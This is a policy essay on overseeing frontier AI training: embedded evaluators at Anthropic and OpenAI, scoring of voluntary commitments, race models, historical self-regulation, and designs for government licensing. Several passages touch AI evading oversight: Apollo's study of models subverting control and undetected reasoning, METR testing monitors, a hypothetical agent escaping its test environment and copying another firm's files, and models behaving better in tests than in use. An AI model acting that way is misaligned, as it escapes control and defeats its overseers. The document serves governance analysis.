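METR has the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier, where evaluators do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture, through its AI business Faculty, and is in early talks with Hugging Face, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

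Anthropic pays Accenture for its work, while the non-profits in its pilots would use their own money, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR can probably afford this, since it reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the laboratories they assess. Accenture would not meet that standard, because it and Anthropic already run a joint business group.

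### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors a month later, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They differ a lot in what they will do:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewards models for subverting control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.
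- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, including failures that the company's own monitors may have missed. It also has a preliminary agreement to test the monitors themselves.
- Transluce, a research non-profit, has a six-week pilot on site to review OpenAI's own alignment tests, as described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
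- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings.

Apollo did not give a start date for its pilot, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relayed a TechCrunch report. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. That seems fair, given who will mainly use the results.

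Apollo has far less access than an employee, as the rules on talking to staff show. It may have substantive conversations only with people OpenAI has approved in advance, though it can ask for others. If one of them mentioned that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo couldn't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently, say from logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

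Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to OpenAI's employees, and that none can read its internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired, called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

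ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI now presents the programme as support for its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but thinks the programme falls short of Altman's earlier, much stronger pledge, and he is probably right on both counts. The accord calls only for some kind of external evaluator, so a company can comply while giving that evaluator far less access than its employees have. Still, OpenAI is letting credible assessors examine training itself, which no law required it to do.

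### Scoring the older pledges

The accord is too new for anyone to have measured compliance properly, but Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tried to measure it for the eight earlier commitments, made in 2023, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They built a detailed rubric from the commitments and used it to score the 16 signatories' public disclosures. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83%.

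The companies did worst on protecting model parameters from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54% (16 × 17 ÷ 5). A zero means Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that earned points. The company may have had excellent security and kept quiet about it, or very little security. The scoring can also be too generous, since a company can earn points for describing a practice that its staff don't follow.

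The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safety, grades companies more broadly in its AI Safety Index. A panel of experts assigns the grades after reviewing evidence on dozens of indicators. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, the highest grade among eight companies, while Meta and xAI got a D. The panel also judges companies on things they never promised, so the grades don't show how well companies keep their pledges. Some of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. In a survey published for the July edition (Future of Life Institute, 2025), for example, OpenAI described how outside testers had received early versions of its o3 model. Such answers can be accurate but omit what the testers were unable to examine.

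The Seoul commitments included a promise to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025, which outsiders could easily check. Twenty companies eventually signed the commitments, while METR's comparison of published frameworks covers twelve companies. xAI had only a draft at the time of the Paris summit and promised a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline, as the watchdog group The Midas Project pointed out, and published its framework in August.

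OpenAI had less trouble with this promise. In its progress report for the summit, OpenAI (2025), the company cited its Preparedness Framework, which it had published five months before the Seoul meeting. OpenAI was entitled to count the framework, but since it predated the meeting, it is little evidence that the pledge changed what the company did.

The Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks are too high is much harder to check. Outsiders might never hear of a training run that a company cancelled to keep the promise. To tell whether a company had broken it, they would need to know the company's test results and its managers' decisions. Embedded evaluators could in principle see both. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they try to verify or falsify each of the developer's safety claims and report publicly. METR's first published assessment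 from inside Anthropic should give some idea of how well this works in practice.

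## When self-regulation works and when it fails

Keeping safety promises costs companies money, mostly because it takes time. Without a law, a company's willingness to spend that money depends largely on how much of the harm from an accident it would suffer itself. Economists call the harm that falls on other people an externality.

### What a month of delay is worth

Suppose a developer could stop a training run for a month to do safety work. The month costs the company r in lost sales and idle staff. It lowers the chance of a serious accident by Δp. The accident would do harm H, and the company would bear a share α of that through lawsuits, lost customers and a lower share price. The company gains from the delay if

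α × Δp × H > r,

but society as a whole gains from it if

Δp × H > r.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a month's delay costs the company $1 billion and lowers the chance of an accident by 1 percentage point. Suppose also that the accident would do $200 billion of harm, with a tenth of it falling on the company. The delay is then worth 0.01 × $200 billion = $2 billion to society, twice what it costs, but only $0.2 billion to the company. A company that considers only its own finances will therefore keep training, even if everyone who works there agrees about the risk.

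Suppose Congress might pass a law that would cost this company $10 billion, and that lax conduct makes the law more likely. Without that threat, the delay costs the company $0.8 billion more than it saves. If skipping the delay raises the chance of the law by 8 percentage points, it adds 0.08 × $10 billion = $0.8 billion in expected costs, so the company would break even by delaying. Above 8 points, the delay is profitable. The threat of a law can therefore sustain self-regulation even if Congress passes nothing.

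The threat of a law works only if it depends on what the company does. If managers expect no law however they behave, or expect one regardless, the threat gives them no reason to accept the delay. It is therefore a bit odd to defend voluntary commitments on the ground that Congress will never act, because if that's right, companies have lost one of their main reasons to honour them.

A law also usually applies to a whole industry, while each company controls only its own conduct. If one company's delay changes the chance of a law by 2 points instead of 8, the threat gives it only a $0.2 billion incentive to delay, and it would rather let its rivals provide the reassurance. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, describes this free riding as a standard problem of self-regulation, because the whole industry often bears the consequences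 of failure.

### Restraint as a way to prevent a law

Companies can also use self-regulation to keep a law from passing. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, start from the cost of political action, since the people who would benefit from it have to organise, raise money and lobby. Suppose (again with invented figures) that a law would be worth $5 billion to the public and would cost them $2 billion to get passed. If companies voluntarily provide a bit more than $3 billion of the benefit, the law would add less than the $2 billion cost of the campaign, so the campaign would no longer be worthwhile.

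In this example the public does about as well as it would have done by paying for a campaign and getting the law. So an industry that regulates itself to prevent a law isn't necessarily tricking the public. Maxwell and colleagues also found that American firms cut their releases of toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation grew. They used membership of conservation groups as a proxy for the threat, which is imperfect because people who join these groups may also be more demanding customers.

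The argument works only if the public can tell how much restraint companies are exercising. American factories have to report their toxic releases, but there is no comparable public record of what happens in a training run. A promise that only looks like restraint might deter a campaign just as well as real restraint, and cost the company less. Companies can also relax their standards once the campaign ends.

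Governments sometimes ask for voluntary agreements because they can't get anything stronger. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, models such agreements as possibly weak tools for use when political opposition rules out a tax. The White House Accord seems closer to this case than to the one where companies restrain themselves under threat, because the same administration had expressly declined to authorise mandatory licensing in its June order.

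Companies sometimes restrain themselves for reasons other than preventing a law. Innes and Sam (2008) list motives including avoiding liability, deterring boycotts and attracting fewer inspections. A company may also want stricter rules because they would hurt its rivals more than itself. A developer that already pays for heavy monitoring might favor stricter rules for this reason.

### Adding rivals

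Now suppose the company has competitors, and a month's delay also lowers its chance of winning a commercial lead worth $40 billion by 5 percentage points. This adds $2 billion to the company's cost of delay, for a total of $3 billion. The cost to society doesn't change, because a rival gains the additional $2 billion the company loses. But for the company to choose the delay, the threat of regulation would have to be worth $2.8 billion, so lax conduct would have to raise the chance of the law by 28 percentage points instead of 8. If all the companies delayed together, none would fall behind, and the cost to each would return to $1 billion.

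*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race. In it, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

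Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version nobody knows how capable anyone is, including themselves. Suppose all teams have the same safety level and one of them cuts its own by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

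s × e / µ = 1 / n, which gives s = µ / (e × n),

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. With µ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions and five teams run a 60% risk.

More surprisingly, giving teams more information raises the risk. With µ and e at 1, letting teams know their own capabilities, or everyone's, raises it from 50% to 67% for two teams and from 80% to 83% for five. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks, and a leader that can see a close rival has more reason to skimp on safety. This is slightly awkward for people who want companies to disclose more, although an outside report on a company's safeguards needn't reveal who is ahead.

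The model leaves out a lot. Teams choose their safety level once and can't respond to each other afterward. There are no customers, courts or regulators. Only the winner can cause a disaster, so the model excludes accidents during training, like the Hugging Face break-in. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also implies that a disaster hits every firm equally. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge several possible refinements, such as different levels of enmity between different teams.

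Later models vary these assumptions. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the race takes many rounds, and an unsafe developer risks a setback that hurts only itself. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that others discover the unsafe conduct, in which case customers reject the product. Both changes make a careless company bear more of the consequences of its carelessness, much like a higher α in the delay example.

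A catastrophe that would hit everyone may do less to slow a race than one that would not. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the size of the shared loss cancels out of each player's decision about when to move, so players deploy "as if the risk were not there". Roughly, holding back doesn't save a player whose rival is going to take the risk anyway. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is the best choice whatever the other side does. It argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so restraint could be in a player's own interest.

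### How much a common rule might change

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify a race among three companies that each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. In one scenario, the most dangerous period of AI development lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule set the same share for all three companies, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%.

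Restraint by one company reduces the risk much less. If only one of the three slows to the level of the common rule, its rivals cut their research from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the risk falls only to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule achieves.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord, which sets no limit on speed. If the accord's audits led every company to raise the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%. With the same share devoted to safety under a common rule on speed, the risk would be about 4%. Part of the difference arises because companies in the model race faster when they are safer, which offsets some of the reduction in risk.

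The direction of these results is more believable than their size. Gan takes the main inputs from a scenario and sets the strength of competition so that the companies race at the assumed speed, so much of competition's importance is built into the model. The gap between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21 if the starting chance of catastrophe is 25% instead of 75%. The common rule also cuts capability research to 0.06% of computing power, which is close to a ban, and the model does not include any resulting loss to customers.

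Gan also finds that the race would slow if every company immediately published its capability findings. This is compatible with the result that information is dangerous, because "information" means something different in each model. Knowing that a rival is ahead gives a company a reason to hurry, whereas having the rival's methods removes the lead. Gan accepts that real companies would publish slowly and withhold some findings. Foreign rivals would also get what was published.

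### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry ran something close to a test of self-regulation without penalties. Its trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, started a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish between companies.

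Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste, but it chose the target. Companies graded their own progress once a year, and the programme required no outside checks. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

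King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with other chemical firms from 1987 to 1996. They took the toxic emissions that 3,606 plants reported to the government, weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was, and compared each plant's total with what would be expected for its size and line of business. Dirtier firms were more likely to join. In the main comparison, members then improved more slowly than non-members.

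The evidence that members did worse is not very solid. When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, the difference was no longer significant, though that test relies only on the few firms that joined or left. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier at the start. The study also measured emissions rather than accidents. But none of the tests showed that members improved faster than non-members, which was the programme's purpose. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so firms could clearly make progress without joining.

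King and Lenox suggest that membership could work as a smoke screen. If good and bad firms are both members, outsiders have more trouble telling them apart, and a bad firm gains the most from joining. This could happen with the White House Accord too, since Anthropic, which has METR staff on site, signed it alongside companies that had not yet hired an auditor.

The programme later became stricter. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry replied that it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. Basta, in the trade magazine *Chemical Processing*, called this development remarkable for a programme that may have begun as a way to prevent regulation.

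### The nuclear institute

Nuclear power is the usual example of self-regulation that worked. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down. The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) on the advice of a panel set up by President Carter, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

INPO sends teams of about 20 people, some on loan from other power companies, to inspect each site for five or six weeks. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* counted 66 sites, which the teams visited every 24 months. INPO keeps its reports confidential, but at an annual conference it shows the chief executives a ranking of everyone's plants from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*.

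A bad grade also costs money, because INPO's ratings affect insurance premiums and coverage, according to slides published by the Washington research institute CSIS. If a plant doesn't improve, INPO can take the matter to the company's board, and its pressure can lead to a shutdown. INPO had less authority at first. Some members challenged it during its first five years, and a review by senior executives then strengthened it.

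The industry accepted all this because one company's accident could ruin the others. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994) takes its title from this sense of shared risk and credits the industry's self-regulation with transforming safety. The blogger Devanney points out that plants effectively insured one another under the Price-Anderson Act, a federal liability law, and adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

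INPO also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, report that INPO twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". He also noted that the industry had few companies and that regulation limited competition between them. A power company that closed a reactor for repairs didn't have to worry much about a rival taking its customers.

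It is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused, because every American plant belonged to it and there are no non-members to compare. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) suggests another explanation, that plants became safer after the industry lost the favourable political and regulatory treatment it had enjoyed since the 1950s.

On the other hand, the watchdog group POGO, in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1999), found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had let serious safety problems remain open for years. If POGO was right, the regulator often failed to act, and INPO may deserve more of the credit. Either way, the nuclear industry had a regulator, so it doesn't show that an industry can do well without one. When a presidential commission considered a similar body for oil drilling after the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010, its co-chairman said the body would be in addition to strong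 federal regulation.

### Asilomar

In 1974, biologists agreed to pause some of their own research. They could by then splice DNA from one organism into another, and some worried about creating dangerous microbes by accident. That July, Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to hold off on certain experiments. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume under safeguards matched to the estimated risk, and that some experiments should wait.

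The pause lasted only about seven months and covered a narrow set of experiments. The participants also gave up relatively little. A laboratory might lose a discovery to a competitor, but it had no investors waiting for a product, and its competitors had stopped too.

In 1976, the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, turned the voluntary agreement into detailed guidelines. Universities had to set up committees to review the work, and a laboratory that broke the rules could lose its grants. The guidelines did not bind companies working without federal money, although many said they would follow them.

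Congress considered more than a dozen bills on the subject in the late 1970s and passed none of them. Many biologists lobbied against the bills, and the existing guidelines helped them argue that a statute was unnecessary. This fits Maxwell and colleagues' account quite well.

From 1978 onwards, regulators relaxed the guidelines that followed Asilomar because the feared accidents had not happened. Asilomar is good evidence that researchers can stop together when they are worried, but weak evidence that the rules prevented a disaster, since one might not have happened without them.

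### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Nuclear institute | DNA guidelines | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared losses | Reputation | Reputation, liability, insurance | Public trust, research money | Mainly reputation |
| Outside inspection | Not required | About every two years | University committees | Started at Anthropic and OpenAI |
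| Penalty for a bad member | Expulsion, never used | Dearer insurance, report to the regulator | Loss of grants | None in the accord |
| Public body behind the scheme | None enforcing the codes | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | National Institutes of Health | No federal regulator of training |
| Commercial competition | Strong | Weak | Weak at first | Very strong |

A serious accident at one AI company would probably hurt the reputation of all of them, and it might lead to regulation. But AI companies don't pay for each other's accidents as nuclear plant operators do, and a smaller accident could even send customers to a rival. All the companies would lose from a catastrophe, but that is also true of the teams in the race models, and they still race.

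Inspection looks surprisingly promising. A nuclear inspection takes 100 to 120 person-weeks every two years, while METR's six people at Anthropic would put in about 300 person-weeks if they stayed for a year. But METR has no agreed standard to grade against, and only some companies have given outsiders this much access. AI companies also can't easily lend inspectors to each other, as power companies do, because the inspectors would learn a competitor's secrets.

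No group of AI companies can impose a serious penalty on its members. A company that left the accord would be somewhat embarrassed, but it could still buy chips and sell its models. Insurers could perhaps change this by refusing to cover developers without an outside audit. King and Lenox also note that antitrust law often restricts an industry's use of penalties, and Gan points out that even the regular meetings planned under the accord may raise antitrust concerns. An agreement to slow down together would carry even more legal risk, so the companies would probably want the government's permission first.

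The biggest difference between frontier AI and nuclear power may be that AI has no standing regulator. A nuclear plant needs a licence to operate, and INPO could report a bad plant to the regulator that issued the licence. In the United States, nobody needs a licence to start a training run. The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic showed companies that the government can hurt them, but a company has little reason to change its conduct if it can't tell what would bring such a letter.

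The threat of a law may now be more credible because Democrats are about to take control of Congress. That gives companies a stronger reason to be careful, but also to restrain themselves just enough to make a law look unnecessary.

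## How government oversight of a training run would work

To oversee a training run, a regulator has to know that the run exists, have a standard to judge it by, and be able to act if it falls short. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, called these visibility, standards and compliance, and later designs mostly differ in how much of each they require. The group, which included staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics, wanted rules to apply before a model's release, partly because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly during training.

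Suppose a company called Alder plans to train a model with 1 trillion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Training is due to start in March and last six months, and Alder wants to release the model in October. It could face either of two systems:

| | Light system | Strict system |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Publish a safety policy | Register the run, submit a safety plan, wait for approval |
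| During training | Report serious incidents within 15 days | The same, plus forecasts, inspections and possible pauses |
| Before release | Publish test results | Pass agreed tests, wait for approval |
| After release | Report serious incidents | The same, plus inspections; the regulator can withdraw approval |

The light system is roughly what California has now. The strict one follows *Certified Safe* (2024), an unusually detailed plan based on the procedure the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses to certify new types of aircraft. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration would carry it out.

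### Which runs count

Alder first adds up its planned compute and compares the total with the threshold, which both systems set at 10^26 FLOP. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that a high threshold limits the burden of regulation, since few companies can afford runs that large and each manages only one or two a year.

If Alder cuts its training data from 20 trillion tokens to 16 trillion, the total falls to 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP and neither system applies. *Certified Safe* would let the regulator also cover runs that are slightly below the threshold or have an unusual design. That would stop the simplest kind of evasion, but companies would be less sure whether their runs were covered.

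Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, identify subtler ways around a compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging a model, and using far more compute than usual on each request. In their example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would normally use about 10^11 FLOP per request, and its developer raises that to 10^14, a thousand times as much. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing threshold rules and found that none imposes any duty based on the compute used to answer requests. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, thought this use of compute threatened the whole threshold approach, though he noted that many of the techniques then in use stopped helping after a point. He suggests that a second, lower threshold for some systems might save the approach.

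Thresholds also go out of date, and regulators could reasonably want to move them in either direction. Efficiency gains are a reason to lower them. By late 2023, according to *Certified Safe*, a model with 7 billion parameters could beat the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. But Belfield expects the threshold to rise, so that it continues to affect only a few frontier systems. A single threshold can't cover only the most advanced models and also cover every model that could do a certain kind of damage, so the regulator has to choose between these aims.

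A revenue test is easier to check and spares small firms, but it would miss a new company that has raised billions of dollars and has nothing to sell yet. A test of abilities is better targeted, but it requires a model to test and an agreed definition of those abilities. The best approach is probably to use compute to decide who must register and test results to decide who faces heavier duties.

### Registering the run

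Under the strict system, Alder tells the regulator how much compute it plans to use, when, and in which data centre. Officials mainly want to know about the run early enough to ask questions, and they don't yet judge whether it is safe. Under the light system, officials may first hear of the model in October, unless something goes wrong before then.

A company could avoid oversight by not registering. Belfield proposes that auditors of the largest data centres receive detailed but anonymised usage reports. He also describes a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't respond in time, it may be in use for an undeclared run. The regulator could then halt the run and penalise both the developer and the data centre.

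The auditor learns only whether a chip is in use, not what it is computing. This protects trade secrets, but the method can't show whether Alder has described a registered run truthfully. Runs spread across many small sites, or moved abroad, would be harder to find. Registration still seems worthwhile, because it places very little burden on a developer and most of the other instruments depend on it. The main drawback is the risk of leaks, which Anderljung and colleagues would limit by having the regulator collect only what it clearly needs and let few officials see it.

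### Approving a plan before training

In the strict system, Alder can't start training until a board of officials and independent experts approves its application. Alder has to describe the model and its data, give a timetable with the compute for each stage, and show that its safety measures and data centre are good enough. It also has to forecast how well the model will do on certain tests at several checkpoints, which are copies saved partway through training.

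Many people doubt that anyone can judge the danger of a model that doesn't exist yet, and Anderljung and colleagues partly agree. Overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add compute and data, but particular skills, such as modular arithmetic, have appeared quite suddenly (some researchers dispute this). *Certified Safe* deals with the problem by comparing the forecasts with results as training proceeds.

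Say Alder forecast that a third of the way through training, the model would solve between 20% and 30% of a set of hacking tasks. The model instead solves 55%. Under the strict system, Alder must revise its later forecasts and probably improve its security, and the board can pause the run. Suppose the board pauses it for a month. Under the light system, Alder's engineers see the same 55%, and the managers decide whether to carry on.

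Alder has some reason to forecast honestly, because forecasting too high brings expensive security requirements and forecasting too low risks a pause. But *Certified Safe* accepts wide ranges for novel models, and a forecast of 10% to 60% would have avoided the pause. The checkpoint tests also miss any ability that nobody thought to test for. So the method works best as a warning of known dangers, which is still more than a regulator would otherwise have.

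The board also needs standards for judging the plan. The FAA can require emergency lights to work for at least ten minutes after a landing, but nobody has an equally precise rule for judging whether a model will deceive its testers. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett and colleagues (2024) compare detailed rules with broad principles, such as a general duty to keep a model secure. Detailed rules are easier to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and encourage companies to follow their wording rather than their purpose. Principles last longer but leave more to the regulator's judgment. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with principles and close supervision, then adding detail as regulators learn.

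Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell are more doubtful about copying drug approval. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), they point out that frontier AI is hard to define as a product and that nobody can reliably estimate the odds of some of the harms. They hope that better tests and experience with other AI rules will make approval more workable. Belfield's plan fits this quite well because it starts with notification, then adds a written risk assessment, and only later requires approval. The risk assessment, at least, has wide support. In a survey of 51 experts that Anderljung and colleagues cite, 94% agreed that leading AI companies should assess risks before training.

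### Reporting incidents

In the fifth month of training, one of Alder's agents gets out of its test environment and copies files from another company's server. Under both systems, Alder has 15 days to report what happened, how it happened, and what Alder has changed since.

Under the light system, the agency that receives the report can ask questions, warn other developers and fine Alder if the report is late or false, but it can't stop the training. Under the strict system, inspectors check the network before training starts and may find the gap the agent would have used. If they miss it, the regulator can suspend the run until Alder closes the gap.

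A company can report only what it notices, and OpenAI's monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. If the definition of an incident includes only actual harm, the regulator also won't hear about an agent that nearly escaped. *Certified Safe* supports a central record that includes near misses, and Anderljung and colleagues want legal protection for employees who report problems themselves. Penalties need care, because a company that pays a large fine for every incident it finds has less reason to look for them.

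### Auditors and private regulators

Critics of regulation often argue that governments lack the expertise to oversee training runs. That is a fair worry in the United States, because the government's testing office is small. Anderljung and colleagues want governments to invest in hiring and training experts. Other designs leave more of the work to private bodies.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes giving auditors deep, secure access to non-public information. If these audits were compulsory, Alder would have to open its logs, test results and security arrangements to an auditor, who would check its safety claims and compare its practices with a standard. The regulator would need enough expertise to tell a good audit from a bad one, but less than it would need to do the audit itself.

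*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that governments require AI companies to buy oversight from private regulators, who would compete to find better methods. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an earlier version of the proposal, distinguishes this from self-regulation because the government decides what outcomes the oversight must achieve.

Alder might look for the most lenient private regulator. The government could withdraw permission from regulators whose clients keep having accidents. This would work reasonably well for common accidents, but for a rare catastrophe, the government would have no accident record to judge by until it was too late. Hadfield and Clark say that regulatory markets won't work in all circumstances, and frontier training may be one of the harder cases.

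Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes optional private oversight. Developers certified by a government-authorised private body would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models, which gives them a reason to join. But this protection matters most after release, and Alder's break-in happened before it had any customers for the model.

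Both private and public inspectors can come to serve the industry they are supposed to check, a problem called regulatory capture. Anderljung and colleagues think a lack of expertise makes capture more likely, because officials then depend on companies for information. Their suggested remedies include making officials wait before they take industry jobs, rotating staff between roles, and involving a wide range of groups in writing the rules.

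The FAA shows that an approval system can work well and still be vulnerable to regulatory capture. *Certified Safe* points out that American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024. But the FAA also left much of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing's own employees, and two of the planes crashed abroad in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The risk of capture is a good reason to design a regulator carefully, but a much weaker reason to prefer self-regulation, under which companies already oversee themselves.

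### Testing before internal use and release

Towards the end of training, Alder's staff start using the model to write code for its successor. A rule that applies only at release wouldn't cover that use. *Certified Safe* treats internal use as a kind of deployment with its own requirements, but it also lists covert internal use as one way a company might cheat.

Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is generally cautious about new AI rules but thinks it fairly practical to require tests before a model helps to build the next one. He asks who would set the criteria and who would decide whether a model meets them. In the strict system, the regulator does both. It would also have to repeat the tests as Alder changed the model, because Kwon and Casper found static criteria to be one of the gaps in current frontier rules.

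During training, Alder and the regulator agree on a list of requirements for release and an experiment to check each one. Alder then runs the experiments. Officials repeat a sample of them, ideally without telling Alder beforehand which ones, and may add tests of their own. They have full access to the model, including its parameters.

Anderljung and colleagues describe four possible results. If a model poses no severe risks, the developer can release it without special restrictions. If the evidence is unclear, the developer should monitor the model closely and take extra care over who gets its parameters. A model that is dangerous in some uses needs safeguards, such as checks on customers' identities. If safeguards can't make the risk acceptable, the developer should keep the model secure and unreleased, and perhaps delete it.

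Alder's model is good at hacking, so the regulator allows a general release only with strong filters and limits the full version to approved security firms. Under the light system, Alder publishes the same test results and chooses its own safeguards. It might choose equally good ones, but if a rival is about to release a similar model, Alder can weaken them without asking anyone. The strict system can also fail, because the model may behave better in tests than in use, or Alder may release a different version from the one it submitted.

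### Stopping a model in an emergency

An emergency stop lets the government halt a model when the ordinary procedure would be too slow. In October, CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* described a draft bill from Anthropic that sets a very high bar for such a stop. The government could act only against a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

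Under Anthropic's draft AI bill, independent evaluators who found such a risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, no other agency could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use.

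Alder's break-in would probably not be serious enough to qualify, although it is the kind of warning that should make someone stop and investigate. A stop also works only while the developer controls every copy of the model, and by the time a risk is clearly imminent, the model may have escaped or been stolen. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill.

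On the other hand, requiring strong evidence and an independent judge's approval to stop a training run makes it harder for an administration to punish a company it dislikes. This protection has mattered more since the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic. One possible compromise is to let officials order a stop of a few days on weaker evidence but require a judge's approval for anything longer.

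### Licences

Licensing makes the strict system's approvals a condition of doing business. The government can license a company, or each training run and release separately. Anderljung and colleagues think licensing makes sense only for the most dangerous activities, when other approaches seem inadequate. They give two American precedents for controls during development. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before they can fly, and most people who handle certain dangerous germs and toxins must register, pass security checks and accept inspections.

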